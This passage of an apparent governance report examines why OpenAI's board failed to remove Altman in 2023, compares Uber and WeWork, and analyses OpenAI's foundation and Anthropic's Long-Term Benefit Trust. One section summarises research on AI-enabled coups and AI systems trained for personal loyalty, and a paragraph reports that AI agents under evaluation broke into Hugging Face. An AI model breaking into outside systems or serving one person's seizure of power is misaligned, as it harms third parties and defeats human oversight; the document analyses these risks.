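Poor preparation is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Staff learned of the dismissal from a short announcement, and nobody they knew and trusted defended it. Nadella said he couldn't get a clear explanation from the directors either. In their letter, the staff criticized the directors' competence and how they had handled the decision. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes their complaint that the board had replaced Murati within two days. If Murati had defended the dismissal and kept the job, some staff might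 have accepted it.

Staff also had money at stake. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the firing put the sale in doubt. The sale was back on after Altman returned, and investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, according to Heeter and Clark in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. If employees had sold all of that stock in equal amounts, each would have received about $1.3 million. The sale gave them a strong reason to want Altman back, but that doesn't prove they signed for the money. An employee who cared only about the mission might also have signed to stop the company from collapsing.

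Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable. It meant 747 people could move together and keep working for Altman, instead of having to find jobs separately or raise money for a new company. Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). Spread over 770 employees, that would be nearly $38 million each. Microsoft also ran OpenAI's servers and had rights to its technology, so it could have rebuilt much of the company outside the nonprofit's control.

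Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. During the crisis, he said in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI. He may not have needed to demand the reinstatement himself, because his job offer let the staff demand it. He told the court that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

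Loyalty to Altman is the hardest explanation to measure. Hundreds of employees posted hearts online to support him, but a public letter probably overstates how many felt strongly. Once most colleagues have signed, anyone who refuses risks alienating both them and a returning chief executive. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that some employees had felt pressure to sign and that many didn't want to work for Microsoft.

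The directors had little control over their employees' loyalty or Microsoft's interests, but they could have prepared better. They lost the staff's confidence partly because they explained so little, and Microsoft then offered the staff jobs. Even a full explanation might not have kept the dismissal in place, since the staff would still have worried about their shares and the company's future.

### Uber and WeWork

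Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Uber, had about 16% of its votes and the right to fill three of its eleven board seats. In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former engineer, published an account of sexual harassment at Uber. The company investigated and dismissed more than 20 people. On 20 June, five large investors gave Kalanick a letter demanding his resignation. *The New York Times* reported that they had about 40% of the votes, so they couldn't remove him on their own. He resigned within hours anyway.

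Uber had lost $2.8 billion the year before, and a public fight with its main backers would have made it harder to raise more money. More than 1,000 employees petitioned for Kalanick's return, but they were less than a tenth of the workforce. He stayed on the board and that September appointed two directors without consulting the other members. The Japanese investor SoftBank then agreed to buy a large stake in a deal that closed in January 2018. As part of that deal, Uber ended all extra voting rights, including Kalanick's.

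When the office-rental company WeWork filed to go public in August 2019, its co-founder Adam Neumann held a majority of the votes because his shares carried twenty votes each. Investors objected to the company's losses, his control and his personal dealings with it. WeWork's expected valuation fell from $47 billion to $15 billion or less, and a $6 billion bank loan depended on the listing. Neumann resigned as chief executive on 24 September and agreed to cut his votes to three per share.

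By October WeWork was weeks from running out of cash, and SoftBank, already its largest investor, rescued it in return for control of the board. If Neumann had blocked the rescue, he would have controlled a bankrupt company. SoftBank also paid him to leave, with a $185 million consulting fee and the right to sell up to $970 million of stock.

| | Altman, OpenAI | Kalanick, Uber | Neumann, WeWork |
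|---|---|---|---|
| Founder's voting power | One board vote in six | About 16%, plus three board seats | A majority |
| Had people seen the main evidence beforehand? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whom did the main funders support? | The founder | His opponents | His opponents |
| Did the removal last? | No | Yes | Yes |

All three companies needed a lot of outside money, which gave their funders power whichever side they took. AI companies spend heavily on chips and data centres, so investors may be able to force out even a founder with a majority of the votes. But Kalanick and Neumann had come to threaten their investors' money, while Altman's investors thought losing him would endanger theirs. A founder who takes dangerous risks while revenue grows is more likely to be in Altman's position. She also needs investors less once the company earns enough to fund its own growth.

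### Staff and suppliers who own part of the profits

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers a general explanation for what happened at OpenAI. It calls employees and suppliers with large stakes in a company's future profits "superstakeholders". An ordinary shareholder can sell or complain, but superstakeholders also provide something the company can't easily replace. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

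Startups create this problem by paying scarce researchers and suppliers partly in shares, because they can't pay them enough in cash. Suppose a risky product has an even chance of tripling a company's value or destroying it. An employee who receives only a salary gains little if the product succeeds and loses her job if it fails, so she will probably oppose it. If she also owns $3 million of shares, the product raises their expected value to $4.5 million, which gives her a reason to support it. OpenAI's staff had seen its valuation rise from $29 billion to more than $80 billion between two share sales.

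The chapter suggests that protecting OpenAI's board from shareholders may even have made matters worse. A board that answers to no shareholders and stays out of daily operations may not realize how strongly employees and Microsoft would react to a dismissal. After the chapter appeared, Sutskever testified that he had expected staff to be indifferent, which fits this explanation well.

The chapter's explanation of why staff resisted is less secure, and the chapter itself calls it speculative. WilmerHale found that the board did not dismiss the chief executive over product safety or the pace of development, so the staff weren't clearly choosing profit over a safety decision. They may have objected mainly to losing their chief executive without a convincing explanation. Employees can also push a company away from profit. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse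 drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let it expire.

One remedy in the chapter is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But somebody has to measure safety, and a board that has drifted from the company's mission could set easy targets. Such awards also usually pay out after about three years, while some dangers might take much longer to appear. A company could instead pay its staff in cash, with money borrowed from people who care about its mission. It might issue bonds that it needn't repay if it meets social goals, or low-interest debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Few lenders would accept those terms on the scale AI companies need. OpenAI has said that it couldn't raise enough even by offering investments with capped profits.

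### What would make a removal last

A board that wants a removal to hold could start by agreeing on a successor who will defend it. OpenAI's directors named Murati but apparently never got her commitment to do so. Before the vote, they could have asked her to promise to stay for a year and to tell the staff that she supported the dismissal. If she had refused, they would have known to wait or find someone else. A successor isn't always essential, however. Uber's senior managers were able to run the company for two months before Dara Khosrowshahi took over because the investors who had wanted Kalanick to leave continued to support the company.

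Protecting the value of employees' shares is more difficult. A company could require buyers in its regular share sales to pay the agreed price even if the chief executive changes. That would have protected the sale pending in November 2023, but only a small part of what employees owned. If they held a tenth of an $86 billion company, a guaranteed sale of $1 billion would cover about 12% of their $8.6 billion stake. Buyers would also want a lower price in return for the risk, and employees who thought the founder was essential would still expect their remaining shares to fall after a removal. Paying employees more in cash would help, but a fast-growing company needs that money for chips.

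Supplier contracts could require the same service at the same price for a year after any change of chief executive. This would reassure staff and customers, but it wouldn't have prevented the reversal of Altman's dismissal at OpenAI, because Microsoft never stopped supplying the company. The directors needed a term that kept Microsoft from hiring Altman and his colleagues together. Courts might not enforce such a term, because California voids most agreements that stop people from working where they choose, and competition authorities object to many agreements between companies not to hire each other's staff. A company with several suppliers would be safer, since any one of them would be less able to take over its work. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider.

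The board should also publish its reasons in enough detail for staff to judge them. Uber's employees had read Fowler's account months before Kalanick left, and WeWork's investors had read its prospectus. OpenAI's board gave employees only a phrase about candour, and the public saw parts of Sutskever's memo only years later. The directors may have wanted to protect their sources or avoid a lawsuit, but they could have prepared a shorter account that Murati and others agreed to confirm.

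Better evidence takes time to collect, and an inquiry is hard to keep secret from the person who runs the company. WilmerHale needed three months and dozens of interviews. If the directors had ordered a review like that before removing Altman, he would almost certainly have found out and could have organised his supporters. They could have reduced this risk by suspending him on full pay during the review and setting a date for the decision. Staff might still have protested, but they would have had less reason to treat a suspension as final.

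### When AI does the staff's work

Employees may lose much of their leverage as AI does more of their work. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. Leaders who want to seize power have always needed other people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems can replace those people and will obey the leader, that check disappears. The report is mainly about the takeover of a country, but it includes the heads of AI companies among those who might attempt it.

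The same reasoning applies to a founder who refuses to leave. A walkout by 97% of staff would stop almost all work at a company where people do everything, but less than 10% of it where AI does 90% of the work. A founder could then ignore staff who wanted her to accept dismissal, and fewer employees would be able to notice and report misconduct. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, check them for hidden loyalties, and avoid giving one person sole access to the most powerful systems.

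The arithmetic may exaggerate how quickly staff lose influence. If people still have to check the AI's work before the company can use it, a walkout by the checkers could halt the company's work, even if they do only a tenth of it. The few staff left after automation might have more leverage than their predecessors, since each would be harder to replace. But a founder would also find it easier to choose so few people for their loyalty.

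Automation could also make a founder easier to remove. OpenAI's board gave way because it couldn't run the company without the staff who wanted Altman back. If AI systems could have kept the company running, the board could have refused the staff's demand. But the new chief executive would need to be able to take control of those systems. If the founder holds the passwords, or has trained the systems to follow her personally, the board's decision may have no practical effect. A removal plan for a highly automated company would need to give several people access and let the board revoke the founder's access immediately.

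A company that replaces people with AI needs more computing power, and usually more money to pay for it. Suppliers and investors could therefore gain some of the influence that staff lose. A founder with hardly any employees might still depend on a cloud provider's willingness to keep her servers running.

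## OpenAI: a nonprofit that appoints and removes the directors

OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman in 2023 because one nonprofit board controlled the whole organisation and answered to no shareholders. OpenAI has since restructured, adding a second board between the nonprofit and the chief executive. The nonprofit still chooses the directors who could dismiss him, but the two boards have almost the same members.

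### From one board to two

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit added a for-profit business and capped investors' profits from it. Fortune (2023) reviewed a map of the structure in which employees, Microsoft and venture capital firms owned a holding company, but the nonprofit had full governance rights over it. According to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, investors had no seats on the board, and directors were supposed to represent humanity's interests. On paper, this structure made Altman very easy to remove for a founder.

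In December 2024, a year after Altman's failed dismissal, OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and hire its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Shareholders would then have elected the board that could dismiss him, as at an ordinary company.

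Not For Private Gain, a campaign led by former OpenAI employee Page Hedley and lawyers from two advocacy groups, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April 2025 to oppose the plan. *An Open Letter* argued that control over how AGI is developed mattered so much to the mission that giving it up would breach the directors' duty to the public. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent California a separate petition against the plan the same month. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles.

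Before it sent that reply, OpenAI had conceded the main point by announcing on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the change to prompting by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta. A week after the announcement, Not For Private Gain wrote to both attorneys general again, partly because OpenAI hadn't settled whether the nonprofit could fire the new company's directors or executives.

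OpenAI may also have kept the nonprofit in charge to guard against a hostile takeover. In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion to buy control of OpenAI from the nonprofit. TechCentral's *OpenAI weighs new rules to stop hostile takeovers* (2025) reported that month that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit board to preserve its directors' power. Like a golden share, such rights can protect a chief executive from an unwelcome buyer.

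The recapitalisation took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The foundation received 26% of the company's ordinary stock, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It controls the company through separate Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint the directors.

### Who can remove Altman now

Altman is the company's chief executive and sits on the boards of both the company and the foundation. He can lose each of these three positions in a different way.

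| Position | Who can remove him | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The company's board | Reportedly two-thirds of the directors who aren't employees |
| Director of the company | The foundation, through its Class N shares | A vote of the foundation's board |
| Director of the company | The company's shareholders | Two-thirds |
| Director of the foundation | The foundation's other directors | A majority was enough in 2023 |

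The two-thirds rule for the chief executive became public during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, described it in a court filing. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), the company adopted the rule in October 2025, and previously a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough.

The new threshold makes less difference than it seems to, because it also bars Altman from voting on his own dismissal.

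| Directors besides Altman, none of them employees | Votes needed under the two-thirds rule | Votes needed for a simple majority of the full board, including Altman |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 7 | 6 |

When Schizer testified in May 2026, the company had seven voting directors, including Altman. Four of the other six could therefore dismiss him, and three could block his dismissal. Schizer reportedly said that Altman needed only two allies, which would be right if the rule counted all seven directors, but not if it counts only those who aren't employees.

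The move from one board to the other matters more than the threshold. The foundation's one fully separate director, Zico Kolter, is a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs its safety committee. Under the old structure, he would have had a vote on whether Altman kept his job. Now he can attend the company's board meetings but not vote.

The foundation can break a deadlock on the company's board by replacing directors. Suppose the company has eight directors besides Altman, and three of them want to keep him, leaving the other five one vote short of dismissing him. If all nine directors, including Altman, also sit on the foundation's board with Kolter, the five and Kolter have six of its ten votes. They can use the Class N shares to remove Altman's three supporters from the company's board, and the remaining five can then dismiss him. If the company instead had six directors besides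 Altman, split evenly, the foundation's board would tie four to four even if Kolter voted against Altman, and he would stay.

### What shareholders can do

The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and under Delaware's default rule it alone could remove them without cause. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), OpenAI's charter also lets holders of two-thirds of the votes remove a director, but shareholders other than the foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

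With 26% of the ordinary shares, the foundation could make it very difficult for the other shareholders to remove a director against its wishes. They held 74%, so they would have needed 90% of their shares to reach two-thirds. Microsoft received about 27% in the recapitalisation, so they could not have reached two-thirds without its support. The foundation's protection weakens as the company issues new stock. If its stake falls to 15%, the other shareholders will need only 78% of their shares.

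Shareholders who remove a director can't choose the replacement. Investors loyal to Altman could remove directors who had voted to dismiss him, but the foundation would fill the empty seats. On a board of nine, they could remove three people and would then have to wait a year. *Not For Private Gain* objects that any such power still weakens the foundation, because investors could remove the directors they consider too devoted to the mission. This is a real weakness, but a much smaller one than a founder holding a majority.

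### The safety committee

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can delay or stop a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company and the foundation to sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair must sit on the foundation's board but not on the company's. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, and any other safety information they get.

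The committee can't dismiss anyone. But a chief executive who misled it or ignored its orders would be defying the foundation, which appoints his board, and that could give the foundation a reason to act.

The charter also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. Directors who dismissed Altman for recklessness with a dangerous model could rely on this clause if investors sued over the fall in the share price. The clause less clearly covers a dismissal like the one in 2023, because WilmerHale found that product safety wasn't the reason for it. The company hasn't publicly defined "safety and security", so directors who lost confidence in Altman's honesty might have to show that his dishonesty concerned safety before they could ignore the cost to shareholders.

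### What the attorneys general can enforce

Neither attorney general can dismiss Altman or choose his successor. Their main power is over the foundation, because state law makes them responsible for supervising charities. An attorney general could sue the foundation's directors for breaching their duties if they kept people on the company's board who were undermining the mission. This gives the public much more protection than it has at an ordinary public benefit corporation, where only shareholders can sue over the mission. But a judge would probably be reluctant to tell directors whom to employ as chief executive without very strong evidence against Altman.

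California also has a signed agreement with the foundation. OpenAI promised, among other things, that:

- the foundation will control the appointment of the company's directors for as long as it holds Class N shares
- most of the company's directors will be independent
- at least one current foundation director besides Kolter will leave or stay off the company's board within a year
- the company will publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission
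- senior managers will be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter

The Superior Court in San Francisco decides disputes under the agreement. The agreement has no expiry date and ends only if both sides consent in writing. It sets no fines for breaking it and does not specify how many votes are needed to dismiss the chief executive.

The foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a reduction in its own Class N rights or a headquarters outside the state. A notice without all the material facts doesn't count, and the attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense. The agreement gives him time to go to court but doesn't let him veto the change.

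Delaware's terms are similar. Jennings, whose office represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries under state law, attached them to her statement of no objection to the recapitalisation. She must also receive advance notice of significant changes in governance. Her announcement sets no end date, and her authority over the foundation lasts as long as it remains a Delaware charity. But both attorneys general are elected, so a promise that relies on them may weaken if their successors care less about it.

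### Almost the same people on both boards

When the new structure began, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Critics consider this overlap the structure's central weakness. Not For Private Gain argues that the right to hire and fire directors would be powerful if the people holding it were loyal only to the mission, but "effectively meaningless" if they were loyal mainly to the company. In that case, it adds, the Class N shares would mostly protect the directors from large investors such as Microsoft.

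Others were harsher. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported similar concerns among experts and advocates in the state.

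OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* answers that the company's structure has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". It argues that because the foundation and the company have the same mission, the mission and commercial success advance together. The attorneys general evidently expected directors who sat on both boards to face conflicts anyway, because they required those directors to take annual training on the separate duties they owe to each board.

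Weissman's claim was too strong. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in 2023, though it couldn't make the decision last. Kolter testified in 2026 that his committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomes this testimony but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. Delaying a model is also much easier than dismissing the chief executive, because the company can release it later.

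The same update gave several reasons to doubt the foundation's independence. By early September 2026, less than two months before the deadline, OpenAI hadn't named a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board. It had instead added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a large enough customer to feature on OpenAI's website. The foundation had hired people to give away money, but it had no chief executive and no publicly known staff to oversee the company, so part-time directors had to do that work.

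The first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was evaluating had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it wasn't necessary. OpenAI had the safety committee oversee its investigation, but hasn't disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs. If the committee didn't know, the foundation's directors, whatever their legal powers, lacked the information they needed to judge the company's managers.

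### Musk's attempt to enforce the founding promise

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, sued in 2024 to enforce its original commitments. The case went before a jury in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching the nonprofit's charitable trust (Swift (2026), in *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims*). He said that Altman "stole a charity", which Altman denied in testimony on 12 May (Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*).

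Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's conversion and remove Altman from its leadership. OpenAI objected that he had asked for Altman's removal as chief executive only weeks before the trial (Perlman, 2026, *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'*). If Musk had won that remedy, a judge would have removed Altman, which the board failed to do in 2023, and a staff petition couldn't have reversed the decision.

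The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case that May. The outcome therefore doesn't establish whether OpenAI's founders made a binding promise or broke one. On appeal, Musk would have to overcome the finding on timing before a court could decide the case on the promise itself.

The outcome shows how difficult it is for a private person to enforce a founder's promise. A donor who sues at the first sign of change may have little evidence of harm, but waiting for evidence may mean missing the deadline to sue. The pension fund that challenged Ken Moelis's veto rights lost for a similar reason. Musk was also poorly placed to represent the public, because he owned a competing AI company and had tried to buy OpenAI. An attorney general doesn't have that conflict of interest, which is a good reason to give public officials the right to enforce such promises.

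Some of OpenAI's promises may not bind the company even if someone sues in time. In the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles separate from the company's certificate of incorporation, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The attorneys general made the company adopt these principles. Not For Private Gain calls that an important concession, but says the promise would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally.

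### What a stock-market listing could change

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a listing. It said it hadn't chosen a date and that "it may be a while" (O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The company was then worth $852 billion and was still spending more than it earned. In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. He told Fortune that OpenAI first had a lot to do on safety, alignment and cooperation with governments, and that this would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public (Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

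Going public wouldn't automatically end the foundation's control. The company needs the foundation's written approval to issue more Class N shares, sell the business, change its mission or alter its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm. The last protection covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", which should prevent the kind of merger that eliminated shareholders' rights at Warner.

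The foundation must also approve any new kind of share that can vote in director elections, except Class B stock, which the company can issue in acquisitions. Altman would therefore need the foundation's approval as well as the company board's help to give himself supervoting shares like Zuckerberg's. But nearly all the foundation's directors also serve with him on the company's board.

Before they buy, some new investors might ask the foundation to give up its right to choose the board, and others might ask for Altman to be protected from another sudden dismissal. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract would survive a listing. OpenAI could answer before it publishes a prospectus, and a commitment would be more valuable while it still has to win investors' trust than after it has their money.

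### The four questions at OpenAI

OpenAI's foundation has the legal power to remove Altman. It can remove any of the company's directors, including him, and can appoint a board willing to replace him as chief executive. Unlike the founders of Meta and SpaceX, he does not control enough votes to stop it.

The directors' willingness to remove Altman is much more doubtful. They would have to act against a colleague, and some of them run companies that buy from his. The foundation's shares were worth nearly $200 billion by September 2026, so a 20% fall in the company's value after a dismissal would cost the foundation about $40 billion that it could otherwise give away. It also holds a warrant for additional shares if the stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A director could sincerely conclude that keeping Altman would do more for humanity than removing him, especially if the danger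 was uncertain and the loss to the foundation was immediate.

Altman's removal would be harder to reverse legally than the removal of a founder who controls the votes, because neither he nor investors who wanted him back could appoint a new board. But the new structure doesn't prevent employees from threatening to quit, which is what brought him back in 2023. The foundation's large stake may even make that threat more effective, because a mass resignation would now destroy much of the money the foundation has for charity.

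Permanence is the weakest point after willingness. Altman said in June 2023 that the board could fire him, but OpenAI replaced the rules he was describing less than two and a half years later. A majority of the foundation's directors could also release Altman from its oversight by giving up its Class N shares, though he can't do this alone. The agreement with California expressly leaves that decision to the foundation's board. Giving up the shares would probably count as a change of control and so require 21 days' notice, but the attorney general would have to persuade a court to stop it.

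## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the stock-market listing

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company and don't sit on its board, so the trust avoids two weaknesses of OpenAI's foundation. But in the three years before Anthropic's listing, the trust often had empty seats, and the public couldn't read the agreement that set out its powers.

### How the trust works

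Anthropic created the trust in 2023 with help from outside lawyers. Three of them, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it is a purpose trust under Delaware law. A purpose trust serves a stated aim, whereas an ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The trust's aim, like the company's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic balances this aim with profit and with the interests of people it affects.

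The trust has seats for five voting trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, and the serving trustees elect their successors. The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive directly. Their main power comes from Class T shares, which let them elect and remove certain directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that these shares carry no economic rights and no vote on general shareholder matters.

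The company must also notify the trust before certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples, transferring a sufficiently capable AI model and transferring a majority of the shares. The 2024 charter gave the trust five days' notice of a share transfer that large. The notice gave trustees no veto, so any who objected would have had to act through the directors they had elected.

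The trust could at first choose one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, and later three. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with few people involved in its decisions, and that checks matter more as its technology affects more of society. The delay also gave the company time to correct mistakes in an untested design. Research on dual-class shares partly supports this order, since founder control seems to help companies most when they are young.

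### Appointments and empty seats

AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked the safety practices of AI companies, obtained Anthropic's charter from Delaware in June 2024. According to its post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the trust would gain a second board seat in July 2024 and a third, enough for a majority, that November. A reader's comment on the post quotes the underlying rule, under which the final stage of this expansion would begin on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The company raised the money well before 2027.

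| Date | Trustees | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson start; Matheny leaves in December | Trust may elect one of five |
| April–May 2024 | Christiano leaves | Trust appoints Jay Kreps |
| November 2024 | | Trust may elect three of five |
| May–June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | Trust appoints Reed Hastings |
| January–February 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | Chris Liddell joins |
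| April 2026 | | Trust appoints Vas Narasimhan |
| May 2026 | | Kreps leaves |
| July–August 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins; Cuéllar leaves | |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | One of the trust's four seats is still empty |

The trust appointed its first director later than it could have. AI Lab Watch understood that this would happen in September 2023, but Anthropic announced the appointment of Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, in May 2024 in *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. An Anthropic employee later told critics online that there had been no deadline, and that the critics were counting from the first day the trust could legally appoint someone. The second director was Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Anthropic quoted Shah, the trust's chair, praising Hastings's leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's challenges for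 society.

On 14 April 2026, the trust appointed Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, to Anthropic's board, and Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority, according to Buntz (2026) in *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control*. The trust had gained the right to elect a majority 17 months earlier. The appointment still came a year before the deadline Anthropic set in 2023, when it promised a majority within four years.

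The announcement did not name the four of seven directors who made up the trust's majority. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, first assumed that the fourth was Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. He then decided that Anthropic was more probably counting Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Her seat had reportedly become one of the trust's in November 2024, and the trust had left her in it. But loops, using the September 2026 charter, places both Amodeis in seats that common shareholders elect and infers that the trust appointed Liddell.

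The majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps resigned on 22 May, presumably because of a conflict of interest. The trust hadn't replaced him by early October.

The trust also had trouble keeping its own seats filled. Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, left to avoid possible conflicts with its policy work, and Christiano, an AI safety researcher, left for a government job. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, was joining and that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms. Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July. Stubbs joined in October, bringing the number of trustees to four (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Going by these announcements, the trust hadn't had five trustees since December 2023.

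An overseer can have empty seats without being weak. One participant in the online debate, who had prepared material for corporate boards, pointed out that a board can keep a list of emergency appointees while it waits for a better candidate to resolve a conflict of interest. The trust could have done the same. But a director appointed mid-crisis would have had to judge the chief executive within days, relying on other people's evidence.

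### Three votes against three

In early October 2026 Anthropic's board had six members and one empty seat. The common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with voting preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. If loops is right about Liddell, the trust had elected the other three.

Suppose those three had wanted to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, and the other three had wanted to keep him. Under Delaware's default rules, a valid meeting would still have needed four directors despite the empty seat, and a majority of those present would have decided.

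| Situation | For dismissal | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six directors attend | 3 | 3 | He stays |
| Razavi supports dismissal | 4 | 2 | He goes |
| His three supporters stay away | 3 | 0 | No valid meeting |
| The trust fills its empty seat with someone who favours dismissal | 4 | 3 | He goes |
| The same, but his three supporters stay away | 4 | 0 | He goes |

The charter gave the chief executive a second vote to break ties, as long as he was also a director. He couldn't use it on matters in which he had a conflict of interest, which would clearly include his own dismissal. But he didn't need it to keep his job, because a proposal that tied three to three would fail anyway. The exception also didn't affect his ordinary vote. If he had abstained but stayed in the meeting, his opponents would still have had only three of the six directors present. Three votes would have been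 enough only if he had left.

The second vote mattered more on other questions. If the board had split three to three on whether to release a risky model, Amodei could have approved the release himself. The trust's directors could have outvoted him if all four of their seats had been filled. The vacancy gave him the deciding vote on many disputed questions, and the trust could have ended that at any time by appointing a director.

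The trustees could also have replaced any directors they had appointed who disagreed with them. If Liddell had opposed the dismissal, for example, they could have removed him and filled both seats, giving them four votes to three. They therefore had the formal power to remove Amodei even in October 2026, provided that no private agreement limited whom they could appoint.

The March 2025 version of the charter raised another doubt. In late 2025 someone bought a copy from Delaware, published it online and pointed out a new clause. For matters listed in a private agreement with investors, the board might need the approval of either the director elected by preferred shareholders or at least 61% of the serving directors. A trust majority of three directors out of five (60%) or four out of seven (57%) would have fallen just short. It isn't clear whether the list included dismissing the chief executive,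 but venture investors' agreements often cover the hiring and firing of executives. The September 2026 charter no longer had the clause, although loops thinks the private agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

### Could shareholders end the trust?

Anthropic acknowledged from the start, in 2023, that "failsafe" provisions let sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees could also agree on changes with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors.

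None of these descriptions gave the size of the required supermajority. AI Lab Watch found figures in the charter, which set out two alternative ways for shareholders to approve changes to the trust's rights.

| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **One vote of all voting shares** | 75% | 85% |
| **Or three separate votes:** | | |
| Founders' common shares | More than half | 75% |
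| Series A preferred shares (early investors) | More than half | 50% |
| Other voting preferred shares | More than half | 75% |

The trust's own shares and any non-voting shares did not count under either route. A change to this part of the charter also needed the support of 75% of the board. On a full board of seven that meant six directors, so any two of the trust's directors could have blocked it.

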